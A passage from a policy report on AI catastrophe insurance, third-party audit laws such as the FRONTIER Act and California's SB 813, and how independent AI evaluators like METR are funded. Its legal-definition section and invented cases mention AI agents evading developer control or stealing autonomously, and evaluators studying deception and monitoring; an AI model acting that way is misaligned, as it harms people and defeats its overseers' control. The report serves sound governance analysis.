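Insurers also fear many claims at once. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model, and each has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the failures are unrelated, an insurer covering all of them can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If one defect would hit every company together, the insurer will pay nothing in most years but has a 1% chance each year of paying $1 billion. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but a $1 billion loss might bankrupt the insurer. It would therefore have a strong interest in testing the underlying model, which deployers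 usually leave to the developer, but it might find it easier to exclude the risk from its policies.

Weil and Trout disagree about which losses compulsory insurance should cover. Weil would have it cover harms that private insurers can afford, because an insurer bankrupted by a catastrophe has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Trout's longer study, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, suggests a mandate focused on catastrophes. He argues that insurers can do little to spread the cost of a rare, enormous loss, so their best protection is to study the risk, monitor the developer and insist on safeguards. The amount of capital behind the policy matters to both arguments, because a fund with $20 billion can lose no more from a $5 trillion disaster than from a $20 billion one.

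Trout would prefer such a fund to be a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers. A mutual of AI developers could pay for research that no single member would fund, and each member would have a reason to want the others tested. His proposed mandate would bar developers from using a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive is not independent enough to check its owner. A mutual is more independent because no member controls its board, but the members could still agree to neglect a risk that none of them expected to pay for.

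If losses exceeded what the industry could cover, a government could cover part of the rest, as the United States does for terrorism and nuclear accidents. AIUC's study outlines a version for AI in which about $500 million of private cover would pay first, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions, then the government. The terrorism scheme limits payouts to $100 billion a year, which is less than 1% of what the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States, though Congress could set a higher limit for AI. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that developers could also sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors would take on part of the risk in return for high yields.

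Free public insurance can weaken the incentive to test, because developers and insurers keep the profits while taxpayers bear the worst losses. Trout (2024) would require the largest developers to buy insurance directly from the government, at a price based on each developer's risk. The government would need accurate tests to set those prices, and so would need much of the technical expertise that Weil's plan leaves to insurers. Trout concedes that a government couldn't pay for an existential disaster either.

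Weil argues that pricing ordinary losses correctly would still reduce the extreme ones, because better containment, monitoring and protection against theft help with both. The attack on Hugging Face supports his argument, since it began with containment failures that could also lead to much worse harm. The overlap is smaller for biological weapons. Testing whether a model can help someone engineer a pathogen does little to help an insurer predict how many claims it will face for wrong refunds or leaked records. For extreme risks, Weil would keep public oversight, require insurers to disclose their assessments and make them liable for false ones.

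## Who chooses the auditor and the risks under the new audit laws?

Insurance covers only some of the harm AI could do, and governments worried about the rest have begun writing audit rules. Most of these rules leave private firms to design the tests, and in nearly all of them the developer chooses which firm audits it.

### Regulatory markets

Much of this approach goes back to "regulatory markets", which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed for AI in April 2023. A government would decide what outcome it wanted, such as a very low chance that a model helps a novice make a pathogen. It would then license private regulators to achieve that outcome, and every developer would have to buy oversight from one of them. One regulator might run a laboratory study with novices, while another might have virologists question the model. The regulators would compete for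 developers' business, and the government would take away the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcome.

Fathom, a nonprofit, promotes licensed private verifiers, which it calls independent verification organisations (IVOs). Weil reports that Fathom based its model legislation on Dean Ball's version of the idea, which Ball compares to bank supervision. Fathom would make certification voluntary for companies, whereas Hadfield would require them to pay for oversight. A developer that expected to fail could stay out of Fathom's scheme, so the verifiers might mostly examine companies that were already careful.

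Supporters expect private verifiers to choose better tests than officials, who know less about AI and take longer to change a rule. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects a market of verifiers to attract former engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and staff from government AI institutes. He thinks competition would keep verifiers good, because no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive.

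Those pressures reward speed and low prices but not strictness. A developer might prefer a competent verifier that asks few awkward questions. To counter this, King relies on licences, which officials could revoke for biased or shoddy work.

That threat works better the more clients a verifier has. Suppose a verifier earns $5 million a year from each of three developers, and one of them will leave if it gets a harsh report. An honest report would cost the verifier $5 million a year, but losing its licence for leniency would cost it all $15 million. If it cared only about money, it would be honest only if it thought leniency carried more than a one in three chance of losing the licence. With six clients, the figure falls to one in six. With a single client, even certain revocation would cost no more than honesty. Few companies build the most powerful models, so some verifiers might well have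 only one or two clients, and officials might hesitate to close one of the few licensed firms.

Another difficulty with regulatory markets is that they rely on officials to recognise bad tests, when the argument for them is that officials understand AI too poorly to write good ones. Officials may still be able to do this, because checking a test is often easier than inventing it. An official who couldn't have designed a hacking test can still pay someone to repeat it. But the government then needs its own money and experts, and a private market was partly meant to reduce that need.

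### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license IVOs. Developers would need an IVO if they had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending would need only a yearly compliance audit, which checks whether a company has followed its own published safety framework.

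The verifier would have a harder job than the compliance auditor because it would have to judge whether the framework, management and safeguards are good enough. To get a licence, it would submit a plan listing the benchmarks and methods it would use, and the Under Secretary would have to find every part adequate. Officials would therefore approve the tests without writing them, though they would also set minimum requirements for assessments and could convene expert panels on particular dangers.

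The developer would hire its own licensed verifier (IVO). For the compliance audit, the bill lets the developer pay the auditor but forbids payment that depends on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The bill has no equivalent clause on who pays an IVO, but since the developer must "retain" one, it would presumably pay. Applicants for a licence must show that they are independent of the AI industry and report where their money comes from. The Under Secretary would write the detailed conflict rules, which would have to set out how a firm that depends on AI companies' fees can be independent of the industry.

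The bill deals much better with suppressed findings. An IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't suppress a bad one. The IVO would also have to describe any limits on its access. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and officials could challenge excessive redactions. If the IVO recommended repairs, the developer would have two weeks to explain what it was doing about them, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether that was enough.

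A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, but not if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This rule discourages leniency, though it may also lead verifiers to protect themselves by listing every weakness they can think of, which would make the important ones harder to find.

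The main risk for a verifier would be losing its licence. The fines in this part of the bill, up to $1 million a day, fall on developers. The bill also protects a licensed verifier from lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. If a verifier deliberately ignored a flaw that led to $5 billion of property damage but no injuries, the owners couldn't sue the verifier. Few firms could survive such a claim, so the protection may be necessary to attract any verifiers. But Weil wants insurers to lose money when their assessments are wrong, and the protection removes that incentive for verifiers.

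King, who supports the bill, points out two gaps in its thresholds. A company that spent well over $10 billion before earning any revenue wouldn't need a verifier, because the requirement applies only to companies that cross both the spending and revenue limits. The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a number the Under Secretary could raise but not lower. It therefore wouldn't cover an equally capable model trained with fewer operations, or a small, specialised biology model, however dangerous it was.

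The bill went to two House committees. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Even after it passed, officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier.

### What California enacted

Weil wrote that California's SB 813, which would have protected certified developers from lawsuits, had failed, but Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill with that number on 9 September 2026. The bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) explains the difference. Under an early version, a court would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators removed that presumption. They also dropped a later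 plan for a state commission and gave the work to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency.

SB 813 is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The agency will designate IVOs that show expertise in assessing AI risks, and each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. A company may pay its assessor at market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rule prohibits a bonus for a good report, but the company can still hire a different assessor the next year if it dislikes the result. Auditors in Gujarat faced the same pressure.

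SB 813 gives companies some reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit was performed is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The clause doesn't mention passing the audit. A developer could cite the audit as evidence of care, while the injured person could ask what the auditor found and whether the developer acted on it. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* considers the clause's exact meaning unclear, so companies won't know how much an audit helps them in court until judges rule on it.

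Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. From January 2029, only auditors on a state register may audit the controls a company needs to comply with California law. They can't review their own earlier work or take a job that would impair their objectivity. The digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that legislators loosened one rule. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law forbids them from seeking or accepting a job there only during the audit, so they could apply as soon as it ends.

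The auditor gives its report to the company it examined. IVOs must also report to the agency and the legislature every year, but these reports cover their methods, governance and funding, not their findings at particular companies. A developer that disliked an audit could therefore keep it private, unless another law or a lawsuit forced it to reveal the findings.

Nine days after signing the law, Newsom ordered the agency to publish the criteria for IVOs by May 2027, eight months earlier than the law requires. Mondaq gives two dates for the new register, 1 May and 1 December 2027.

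The order also asked four outside experts, including Hadfield, to advise on stronger rules. Their advice informed *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a state report dated 16 November. The report recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This plan closely resembles the one Hadfield and Clark proposed in 2023.

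The report departs from a free market on one point by suggesting that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting AI companies hire them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Companies would apparently still pay, because the report also proposes a surcharge on their auditor fees to fund public computing.

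None of this is binding until legislators act. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### The rules compared

The table shows the position in December 2026. The FRONTIER Act has two rows because its two kinds of audit work differently.

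| Measure | Status | Who defines the risk | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Bill, not law | The bill; the IVO chooses tests and officials approve them | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Presumably the developer | Under Secretary and developer together; the public gets a redacted copy |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Bill, not law | The bill, then the developer's own framework | Developer | Developer | Developer first; officials and the public get a redacted copy |
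| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law, taking effect in stages | Whichever state law the audit concerns | Company, if it wants an audit | Company | Company |
| Connecticut IVO pilot | Law | State goals and the IVO's standards | Company, from up to five approved IVOs | Company | Probably a court, if the company relies on its certificate |
| EU Code of Practice | In force; signing is voluntary | The Code, plus other risks the developer identifies | Developer | Developer | EU AI Office |
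| White House Accord | Signed September 2026; voluntary | Apparently the companies | Apparently the companies | Apparently the companies | Apparently up to the companies |

The Connecticut row is based partly on Weil's account of how IVO schemes usually work. The state enacted its pilot in spring 2026. A certificate would help a company in court but wouldn't shield it completely. Virginia has only asked a state commission to study the idea.

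Europe's Code asks developers to bring in qualified outside evaluators as well as test their own models. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. The second exception gives developers some reason not to search very hard, although the AI Office can ask questions and run its own evaluation.

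The Associated Press reported that six companies signed the White House Accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so a company that hired a lenient auditor, or none, would risk only embarrassment and the administration's displeasure.

Illinois's SB 315 is not in the table. The Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, from Fathom, groups it with transparency laws in California and New York, which require developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. Under such laws, developers have considerable say over what counts as a serious danger because they write the framework.

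The Illinois law may matter less if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists the Illinois law, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the Act's targets. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the Act would affect existing duties, but California would probably lose the chance to require IVO testing for catastrophic risks or assign the auditors itself. Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum that states can exceed.

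### How a legal definition steers testing

A verifier has to spend its time on the risks that the law tells it to assess. In the FRONTIER Act, a "catastrophic risk" must be foreseeable and material, and must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- It helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with help that isn't publicly available.
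- It carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The next table applies the definition to some invented cases.

| Case | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives unpublished advice on a pathogen that kills 60 people | Yes | Help with a weapon, above the threshold |
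| An agent acting alone steals $2 billion in one attack | Yes | Theft without human oversight |
| A model repeats textbook instructions that someone uses to kill 60 people | No | The information is already public |
| A criminal directs a model at every step of a $2 billion extortion using faked videos | Probably not | A person is in control, and no listed weapon is involved |
| A chatbot encourages 200 users to harm themselves over a year | No | Separate incidents, and not one of the three routes |
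| A hiring system rejects 100,000 qualified people because of their race | No | Neither the harm nor the conduct is on the list |

These boundaries affect both which subjects testers pick and how they design the tests. Help with a weapon counts only if it isn't publicly available, so a verifier learns little from a biology quiz, even if the model gets every answer right. The verifier needs a human uplift study, which is slower and more expensive. For cyberattacks, the verifier would want to know whether an agent can finish an attack by itself. It would have less reason to study how much the model speeds up a human hacker, unless the model was helping to build a cyber weapon.

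Whether an audit must cover manipulation depends on which risks each text lists. Europe's Code includes it among its four large-scale risks, so a developer that signs the Code has to assess it. The early version of SB 813 also named "malign persuasion", alongside weapons, hacking and models that act or copy themselves without permission. The FRONTIER Act leaves manipulation out, so a verifier could study it only as a step towards a listed risk, for instance if a model persuaded a guard to open a laboratory. A federal audit would therefore do little to fill the gap that most developers leave on manipulation.

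The bill also doesn't cover discrimination, privacy, energy use or the treatment of data workers. The developer's framework must address catastrophic risks, and the IVO judges whether it does so adequately. An IVO that found a serious racial bias would have no duty to report it. An audit law could reduce testing in these areas if developers moved staff from voluntary tests to compulsory ones, though nobody has measured whether that happens.

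Supporters can reply that other laws deal with these harms. The bill preserves general laws, rules on how people use AI, and protections for children. A state could still require bias audits of hiring software, as New York City does. A narrow definition also makes the verifier's job possible, because an organisation told to assess every harm an AI model might cause would probably examine most of them badly.

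California's enacted law, by contrast, lists no risks. Its audits cover whatever state law requires of an AI system, and California has laws on powerful models, privacy, deepfakes and chatbots for children. An audit can therefore cover everyday harms that a law already addresses. But the audits are voluntary, so a company can commission one on privacy and none on anything else.

The FRONTIER Act also defines how much risk is acceptable. A developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $10 billion. Under a literal reading, its safeguards are adequate. They would be adequate even if another safeguard, priced at $1 billion, could halve the risk and so cut the expected loss by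 $5 billion. The test compares only the model's total benefits with its total risk, so it doesn't matter whether another precaution would be worth its price.

This also requires an estimate of the model's benefits, which the verifier can't get from evaluating the model, and the developer will have the most optimistic figures. Two honest verifiers could get the same score on a biological weapons test and disagree about whether the model passes, because only one believes it will speed up drug research. A developer would have a reason to hire that verifier.

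### The arguments over licensed verifiers

Weil, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, considers it a key flaw that developers select and pay their auditors. His criticism applies especially well to California's law, under which a developer can choose whether to have an audit, who does it and whether the public hears about it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would choose only the verifier, but could still use that choice to reward leniency.

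Views of the bill differ within the institute. King quotes its researcher Charlie Bullock, who called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Bullock had judged the earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, harmful overall. That draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models much more broadly, and more than 200 state legislators signed a letter against the provision. Bullock's praise for the FRONTIER Act is compatible with criticism of how it selects auditors, since an audit by a badly chosen auditor could still be better than no audit.

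In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, accepts that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in different expertise. But it warns that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend, and that people disagree about which risks matter most and how they would arise. A licence can't solve these problems, and official approval may lead readers to trust unreliable results.

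King would treat the same uncertainty as a reason to keep methods out of the law, so that verifiers could try different tests and change them as the science improved. That seems right for the choice of methods, provided officials learn which ones worked. The argument is weaker for the choice of risks. The bill fixes those in advance, and competition can't add others because a developer looking for a cheap assessment has no reason to pay for subjects the law leaves out.

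Fathom's article compares independent verification to crash-testing a product, and contrasts it with auditing whether a company kept its promises. The article discussed the earlier draft, and the FRONTIER Act doesn't quite guarantee such a test. A verifier must assess the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards, but could in principle do much of this by reading the developer's own test results. Whether it must also test the model itself would depend on the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. This matters because a verifier that runs no tests would be giving an opinion on the developer's evidence rather than producing new evidence.

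Fathom recognises that voluntary schemes have limits, and its *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* argues that only government can set mandatory baselines for everyone. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source, but SB 813 ended up without a mandatory baseline. Fathom may have accepted a weak law as a first step. Supporters could point to the November report, which proposes to build compulsory testing on the IVOs that SB 813 created.

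The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California laws because they would add a separate state regime before national and international standards had settled, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws*. OpenAI supported both. A large developer can easily accept an audit it doesn't have to buy, so OpenAI's support is weak evidence of whether the laws are strict. But OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements, which would cost it more.

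The FRONTIER Act could make developers' choice of verifier matter less, because it would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. Officials could have a different verifier repeat a random share of the work, much like the back-checks in Gujarat, and a lenient verifier could then expect to be caught. But the bill doesn't require officials to use the power that way, and they would need experts who could tell an honest disagreement from a careless test. The earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget, and given it a role in the scheme. King thinks Congress should still invest heavily in CAISI, but under the FRONTIER Act developers' fees would cover only the cost of registering them.

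## Can evaluators be funded without the developer choosing them?

Nearly all the new audit rules let a developer hire its own auditor. Several of the best-known evaluators avoid this arrangement by relying on donations, and researchers have proposed ways for developers to pay for testing without choosing who does it. Most of these proposals put developers' money into a common fund, which assigns the testers.

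### Donations to METR

METR, the nonprofit with six staff embedded at Anthropic, shows that an evaluator can raise large sums from donors. In August 2026, it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. That figure isn't directly comparable with its $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. The news site Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles the $71 million to get an annual rate of $142 million, but one strong half-year doesn't reliably predict the next. Still, the commitments far exceed the roughly $15 million that METR said in November 2025 it could use in 2026, about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work.

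METR's first large grant came from the Audacious Project, a group of donors based at TED, the conference organisation. The group committed about $38 million to Canary, METR's joint project with the research institute RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of this was for METR (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). The donors include the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott (RAND, 2024). In 2024 the group also backed unrelated causes such as school meals and reef conservation.

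METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations made by their employees or at their direction. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once described a looser rule that allowed gifts from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding. Under the stricter rule, METR gives up a potentially large source of money, since many of these employees own valuable shares, but those shares also give them a stake in METR's findings.

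METR accepts free use of developers' models for its evaluations, research and engineering. Barnes listed this among METR's conflicting incentives. With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably pay for much of this use if a developer stopped providing it for free, but it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model that the developer didn't want to share.

Some of METR's income is public money. Its supporters include the AI Security Institute, and METR has a small contract to advise the EU AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

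### Evaluators that charge for their work

Other evaluators sell services to developers. Apollo Research was still asking for donations in its *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024). Thirteen months later, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It cited fast-growing demand for its research and evaluations, and set up a separate team to build safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents.

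An evaluator that also sells products can have a second conflict of interest. If a developer bought Apollo's monitoring software, Apollo might hesitate to report that the developer's monitoring was weak. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud while auditing the energy company Enron and earning millions from it in consulting fees. A separate product team reduces this risk, as long as the evaluators' pay and promotion don't depend on the product's sales.

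FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, caps its income from developers at 10% of its total revenue, according to its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*. The page also says it charges developers market rates where practical, so that donors don't subsidise private companies. Under such a cap, an evaluator with $10 million of revenue could earn at most $1 million from all developers combined, so it could survive losing any one of them. But to grow, an evaluator at the cap must raise nine dollars elsewhere for every extra dollar it takes from developers.

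| Evaluator | Money from developers | Free use of models | Limits on independence that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Yes | Needs developers' permission to see unreleased models |
| AVERI | No cash from leading developers or their executives | Credits from six companies | Needs access to non-public information |
| FAR.AI | Up to 10% of revenue | Not part of its published policy | Confidentiality agreements often stop it discussing tests of unreleased models |

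AVERI is an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Brundage is most confident that an auditor should adopt an explicit payment policy. Without one, it may drift towards taking money from the companies it audits and lowering its standards, as he thinks financial auditors did.

### What donors choose to test

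Donors influence what gets evaluated mainly by deciding which evaluators have enough money to operate. METR will use its recent funding for work on autonomous AI, AI that improves itself, monitoring systems and incidents involving AI agents. An evaluator that wanted to study privacy would have to find its own donors.

Some donors choose a subject more directly. Founders Pledge gave $700,000 for two projects on manipulation, about 1% of what METR raised in six months, though one charity's grants and one evaluator's fundraising don't show how donors as a whole divide their money. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that when developers share non-public information with outside evaluators, the work concentrates on biological, chemical, nuclear and hacking risks, and on deception by AI. These are common priorities among donors, but also among governments and developers, so donors may not be the reason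 for this focus.

Having many donors doesn't guarantee variety in what gets tested if they take advice from the same people. Suppose five donors each pay for a test of one risk from a list of ten. If they choose at random, they will cover about four different risks on average, but if they all follow the same adviser, they may cover only one. METR's supporters include pooled funds and donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so fewer people made separate decisions than its list of supporters suggests. The same few funders also recurred in the count of evaluations in system cards.

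The best defence of these donors is that they pay for tests private buyers neglect. A bank will pay to find out whether its chatbot leaks account details, but it has little reason to study whether an AI agent could escape its developer's control. Donors have also funded work that helps the whole field but is hard to sell. For example, the EvalEval Coalition developed a common format for evaluation results, and Founders Pledge gave it $63,000 for a public dashboard where people can compare those results.

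This defence justifies a focus on neglected risks, not all of which are catastrophic. Few developers report on the working conditions of the people who label their data, and customers have little reason to pay for a study of those conditions. Donors could fund one, but they would still need the developer's records.

### Donors who own shares in a developer

Donors can have a financial interest in a developer too. In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR ultimately relies on money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation, Good Ventures, owns Anthropic shares. Bass said the money reached METR through Good Ventures and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Protos reported the allegation without checking it. METR's published list of supporters includes neither organisation, though METR says it has many other supporters. Moskovitz replied that he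 gets no personal benefit from the shares, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the shares had not gone to his organisation.

Forbes estimated the donated holding at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which could be worth over $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. If a harsh safety report reduced that valuation by 1%, a holding of this size would lose about $77 million, more than METR raised in six months. The foundation would have less to give away, though nobody would lose money personally.

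None of this shows that a donor influenced METR, which in May publicly criticised Anthropic's argument about automated research. But a ban on gifts from developers' employees doesn't cover a shareholder who works elsewhere. Evaluators could ask large donors to disclose shares in developers, or refuse money from anyone whose stake exceeds a set limit.

### Proposals for pooled money and assigned testers

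Donors can also lose interest. Koivula and Tlaie called philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient in July 2025. METR's fundraising has since weakened the second complaint, at least for the best-known evaluator, but not the first. They propose an AI Assessment Fund that would work as follows:

1. Leading AI companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and donors can add more.
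2. An independent nonprofit runs the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.
3. The fund decides which assessors qualify, based on their record and their security, and approves a set of testing methods.
4. The fund chooses an assessor for each company and pays it.
5. After a set period, a different assessor takes over.

Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face penalties. A developer couldn't reward a lenient assessor with more work, because the fund would decide who got it. The developer might still influence which risks the assessor examined, since industry would advise on the approved methods. If the fund approved ten methods for testing hacking and none for manipulation, a different assessor would still have no approved method for testing manipulation.

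Koivula and Tlaie take their model from TÜV, the German inspection associations. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. This precedent suggests that an industry can fund its own inspectors, but boiler owners had a strong interest in honest inspections because an explosion would destroy their own property. AI developers would bear a much smaller share of the worst losses.

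AI companies already have a small shared fund, the AI Safety Fund, which their trade association, the Frontier Model Forum, set up with philanthropic partners in 2023. It started with more than $10 million for research grants, and the Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, initially ran it. Koivula and Tlaie suggest expanding it to create the fund they propose. The existing fund shows that competitors will pool money, but paying for research is less threatening to them than letting an assessor sent by a shared fund examine their next model.

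The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors, oversee them and assign them to audits. Developers could opt in and pay a fee. The paper argues that private auditors should do the technical work because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to rely on their own expertise. However, the same political pressure could affect the clearinghouse. An administration could assign a strict auditor to a company it disliked and a lenient one to an ally.

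*Frontier AI Auditing* lists several other funding sources in an appendix but recommends only further research, because there is little evidence on how well they work. It focuses particularly on payment by insurers or regulators, who have more reason to want an accurate result. The table lists these options alongside the detailed proposals. The appendix gives little detail on who would assign testers or choose risks, so the entries on those points in the last four rows are inferences.

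| Arrangement | Who pays | Who assigns the tester | Who picks the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Developers and donors | The fund, by awarding grants | The fund, through its calls for research |
| AI Assessment Fund | Developers, perhaps with donors | The fund | Largely the fund, by approving methods |
| Federal clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | Probably the clearinghouse, through its standards |
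| Insurer pays | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer, guided by what it covers |
| Regulator's pool | Probably developers | Regulator | Regulator |
| Business customers pay | Companies in regulated or high-stakes fields | Customers or a body acting for them | Customers |
| Industry levy | Developers | Industry body or independent organisation | Whoever runs the levy |

Brundage has raised a simpler rule for funding audits on a large scale, in which "auditees can pay but not select". A developer could pay its auditor directly, without a pool, as long as someone else chose the auditor. A pool would still help if the auditor's price varied, because it would prevent the developer from delaying payment or disputing the bill after an unfavourable report.

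### How much a levy could raise

Anthropic stated in May 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. A 0.1% levy on that amount would raise $47 million a year from one company, about two thirds of METR's commitments over six months and roughly three and a half times METR's contributions in 2024. Anthropic could clearly afford the levy, since it expects to put an average of at least $200 million a year into its arrangement with Accenture.

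Koivula and Tlaie estimate that a levy of 0.05% on capital spending would raise between $10 million and $50 million from each top company. But a developer that rents its computers may have little capital spending to tax, and a levy on revenue would raise nothing from a developer that spends billions before selling anything. A levy on all computing costs, rented or owned, would apply to both, though officials would need to see the companies' bills.

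A voluntary pool could also become dependent on its largest contributor. If one developer supplied $47 million of a $100 million pool, its departure would cut the pool's income by nearly half. To keep that developer from leaving, the pool's managers might assign it a lenient evaluator. A compulsory levy would remove the threat of withdrawal. Without a law, developers could reduce that threat by committing their money several years in advance.

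A shortage of evaluators, rather than of money, may limit testing. At an assumed cost of $500,000 a year for each evaluator, including computing, $47 million would pay for 94 people for a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and that organisations dedicated to evaluating the most advanced AI had only a few hundred full-time employees between them. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising. A new funding pool that offered higher salaries to the same people would produce little extra testing at first, so it would have to spend some of its money on training.

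The companies' recent promises to embed evaluators have made the question more urgent. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says evaluators need "a viable business model". A levy would give them steadier income than donations, but only if it paid for work that lasted longer than a single model release, since an evaluator can't easily hire a biologist, for example, on a three-week contract.

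### The plan to assign credit raters

The United States came close to assigning credit-rating agencies to banks. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that turned mortgages into securities could choose which agency to pay for a rating. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, that would have removed this choice for the first rating of each such security.

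The issuer would still have paid, but a board overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would have chosen the rating agency. Investors' representatives would have held a majority on the board. The board could have assigned agencies by lottery, by rotation or by a formula that gave more work to accurate agencies, but it couldn't have considered which agency the issuer preferred. Issuers could still have bought additional ratings from agencies they chose.

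Congress left the board out of the final Dodd-Frank Act that July. Instead, it told the SEC to study the idea and to create an assignment system if the agency judged one necessary. The SEC staff's December 2012 report did not recommend the board. The agency held a public discussion the following May but did not adopt the plan.

Opponents argued that agencies with a guaranteed share of the work would have less reason to compete on quality, and that a board might send a complicated security to an agency that didn't understand it. Investors might also have treated a rating as the government's own opinion. Rewarding accurate agencies would have been difficult because it can take years to find out that a rating was wrong. The rating industry and many issuers had a commercial interest in keeping the old system, but that doesn't make these objections invalid.

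The SEC already had a less intrusive alternative, a rule that required issuers to make the information they gave to a hired rating agency available to other agencies, which could then publish unsolicited ratings. Few did, probably because nobody paid them. A similar rule for AI could give several accredited evaluators the same access as the one a developer hired, but a pooled fund would have to pay for their work.

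Assigning AI testers would be harder in one respect than assigning credit rating agencies, because someone would also have to decide which dangers to test for. Every credit rating concerns the same risk, that the borrower won't repay, so the board only had to choose an agency. Picking AI testers by lottery wouldn't determine what they test for.

### Skill, capture and delay

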